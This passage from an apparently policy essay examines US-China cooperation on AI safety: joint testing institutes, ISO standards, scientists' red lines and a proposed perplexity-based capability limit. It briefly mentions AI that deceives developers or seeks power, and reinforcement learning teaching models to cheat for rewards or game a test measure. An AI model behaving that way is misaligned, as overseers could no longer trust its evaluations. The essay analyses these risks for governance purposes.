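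Supporters can answer that access can be partial. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear energy, but suppliers could sell a country a power reactor without teaching it to enrich uranium. An AI agreement could similarly offer supervised use of a strong model, security patches and help setting up a testing laboratory, but not model weights or chips. This would probably satisfy many developing countries more than it would China, which has capable models of its own and mainly wants the chips.

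### Where countries already share more

The best evidence that states share more than general rules comes from government institutes that test AI. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network, which Britain coordinates, dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

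The network's first three joint exercises quickly became more difficult. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, whether it made things up when summarising a text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran the tests could change the results. In the next exercise, more members tested two open-weight models in ten languages for harms such as privacy violations and help with crime. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers concluded that people still had to check evaluations made by AI models.

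The third exercise, published in July 2025, examined agents, which act through tools instead of only answering questions. It covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Testers found that choices such as how many attempts an agent gets could affect the results. If friendly institutes running the same test can get different results because of such choices, rivals would need to agree on these details before relying on each other's results.

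Even these allies kept the most sensitive work in a smaller group. The multilateral exercises used models that were already available, and none focused on biological weapons. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested some new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including for biological and hacking abilities, and shared their findings with each other. So trust varies among the network's members, as well as between the network and China.

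China does not belong to the network. In early 2025 Chinese organisations set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities, laboratories and state institutes that presents itself as the counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Foreign testers now have someone to talk to, but they do not yet have a Chinese partner in joint exercises. The ten languages in the second exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, so a comparison with Chinese testers would have been useful.

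China and the United States write technical standards together. Both vote in the AI committee run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which first met in Beijing in 2018 and has an American secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organisations should manage AI risks, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing a system's effects. Companies can hire auditors to certify that they follow it. Anthropic is certified, and China has adopted the text as a national standard. But the standard describes a management process and sets no limit on what a model can do, so a certified company could still release a model that helps with weapons.

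James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control needs. The ISO/IEC committee's work supports his claim that this is feasible, but it also shows the limit, since the texts both countries accept are general.

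Scientists have been more specific than governments. The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025 after a conference of over 100 participants from 11 countries, lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. Participants included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The Singapore Consensus notes that competitors may have reason to share some safety work, as rival aircraft makers do.

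The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in 2023, bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for work on verifying such limits. These statements go much further than anything the two governments have signed, because the scientists speak only for themselves. The dialogues show that people from both countries can agree on the content of deeper rules, but it is hard to show that the statements have changed a government's policy.

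China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, including Pakistan but no major Western democracy. The organisation's priority is access to AI. Roytburg describes its pitch to the developing world as sharing AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. In his opening speech, Xi emphasised openness but also asked countries to keep AI secure and under human control. If the organisation later ties access to safety testing, it could spread standards to countries that the Western network doesn't reach.

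| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its launch | Test methods and results, mostly on available models | None |
| American and British joint testing | Two allies | Results on new models, including sensitive abilities | None |
| ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies | Definitions and management rules | Full voting member |
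| Singapore Consensus | Individual researchers | Public research priorities | Chinese researchers took part |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists | Proposed red lines and policies | Chinese scientists help lead it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries at its launch | Access to AI, with safety as a stated aim | Founder |

The arrangements that include both Americans and Chinese produce public documents, while those that handle sensitive results include only allies. This fits the view that deep sharing has to start among allies. Rivals may still be able to do more, since neither government has seriously tried a joint test yet. The network's tests moved from academic questions to hacking agents in about eight months, which suggests that technical cooperation can deepen quickly once governments allow it.

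### Limits on capability

Limits on AI capabilities would be the hardest step beyond the baseline. Testing and safeguards change how a developer builds or releases a model, but a limit could stop it from building the model at all. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped.

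On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

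Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the passage has four words, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid models that score below some number until the developer had shown adequate safeguards.

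A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is appealing because a tester can compute one number from a fixed text, without writing a dangerous exam. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly as developers train larger models on more data. But people's scores can't serve directly as the limit, because even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do, as Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022). Someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which real ability.

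Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, can make a model far better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, for instance by training a model to predict the test text worse while keeping its other abilities.

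Kaplan's third objection is that a perplexity limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which would still be unrestricted. This could be worse than no limit, because reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for rewards, as OpenAI found when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. A limit would be safer if it combined perplexity with tests of what the finished model can do, though the two sides would then have more to argue about and more to reveal.

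Kaplan's publication shows that a company can disclose its own scores without losing much. Checking a rival's scores would be much harder. Developers divide text into pieces differently, so the two countries would first need a common unit, such as uncertainty per character. They would also need to agree on a balance of English and Chinese passages and keep the passages secret so that models couldn't memorise them. Inspectors would need to test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, a version that closed developers usually don't release. They would also need to confirm that no better model existed elsewhere, which requires computing cluster records that verification researchers are still working out how to collect.

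Sharing the scores of unreleased models would reveal how far ahead or behind each country was. A developer would also have to show someone its safeguards before it passed a limit. If each government approved its own companies, the other would suspect it of being lenient. Convincing a rival's experts would instead require evidence about weaknesses in the safeguards, which is some of the most sensitive information a developer has.

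Where the limit is set also matters politically. A limit at the level of the best American model would hold American companies back while Chinese companies a few months behind caught up, and Washington would see this as giving away its lead. If only the first country to build strong safeguards could go beyond the limit, Beijing might see it as a way to keep China second. Companies could try such limits within the United States first, but the proposal would then depend on Chinese developers not overtaking them. Bessent objects to a pause for the same reason.

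### What evidence would favour each position

The disagreement is partly about facts, so events could change it. The next serious incident would be especially informative, because it would show whether either government sends a warning even when that is embarrassing.

| Position | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps first | A government acts on a real alert, and the two sides then agree on a definition or test they couldn't agree on before | The channel stays unused during an incident that both governments know about |
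| Stop at the baseline | A safety exchange gives a rival a method that clearly speeds up its models, or serves as cover for spying | Exchanges on testing reveal useful facts about the rival's dangers without a traceable loss |
| Democracies first | Chinese developers adopt the network's tests to keep foreign customers | Other countries adopt a separate Chinese standard, and companies build different models for each bloc |
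| Safety with access | Countries that receive models and defensive tools accept outside testing and keep accepting it | Recipients take the technology and refuse the testing |

Evidence about leaks will be the hardest to interpret. Chinese developers improve through their own research, published papers, distillation and talent, so a strong new Chinese model after a safety exchange would be very weak evidence of a leak. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from about 15 percent earlier in the year. The gap narrowed before any announced exchange of testing methods between the two governments. To find out whether an exchange leaks, officials would have to record in advance what they were sharing and what the other side already knew, then look for those methods in later Chinese work.
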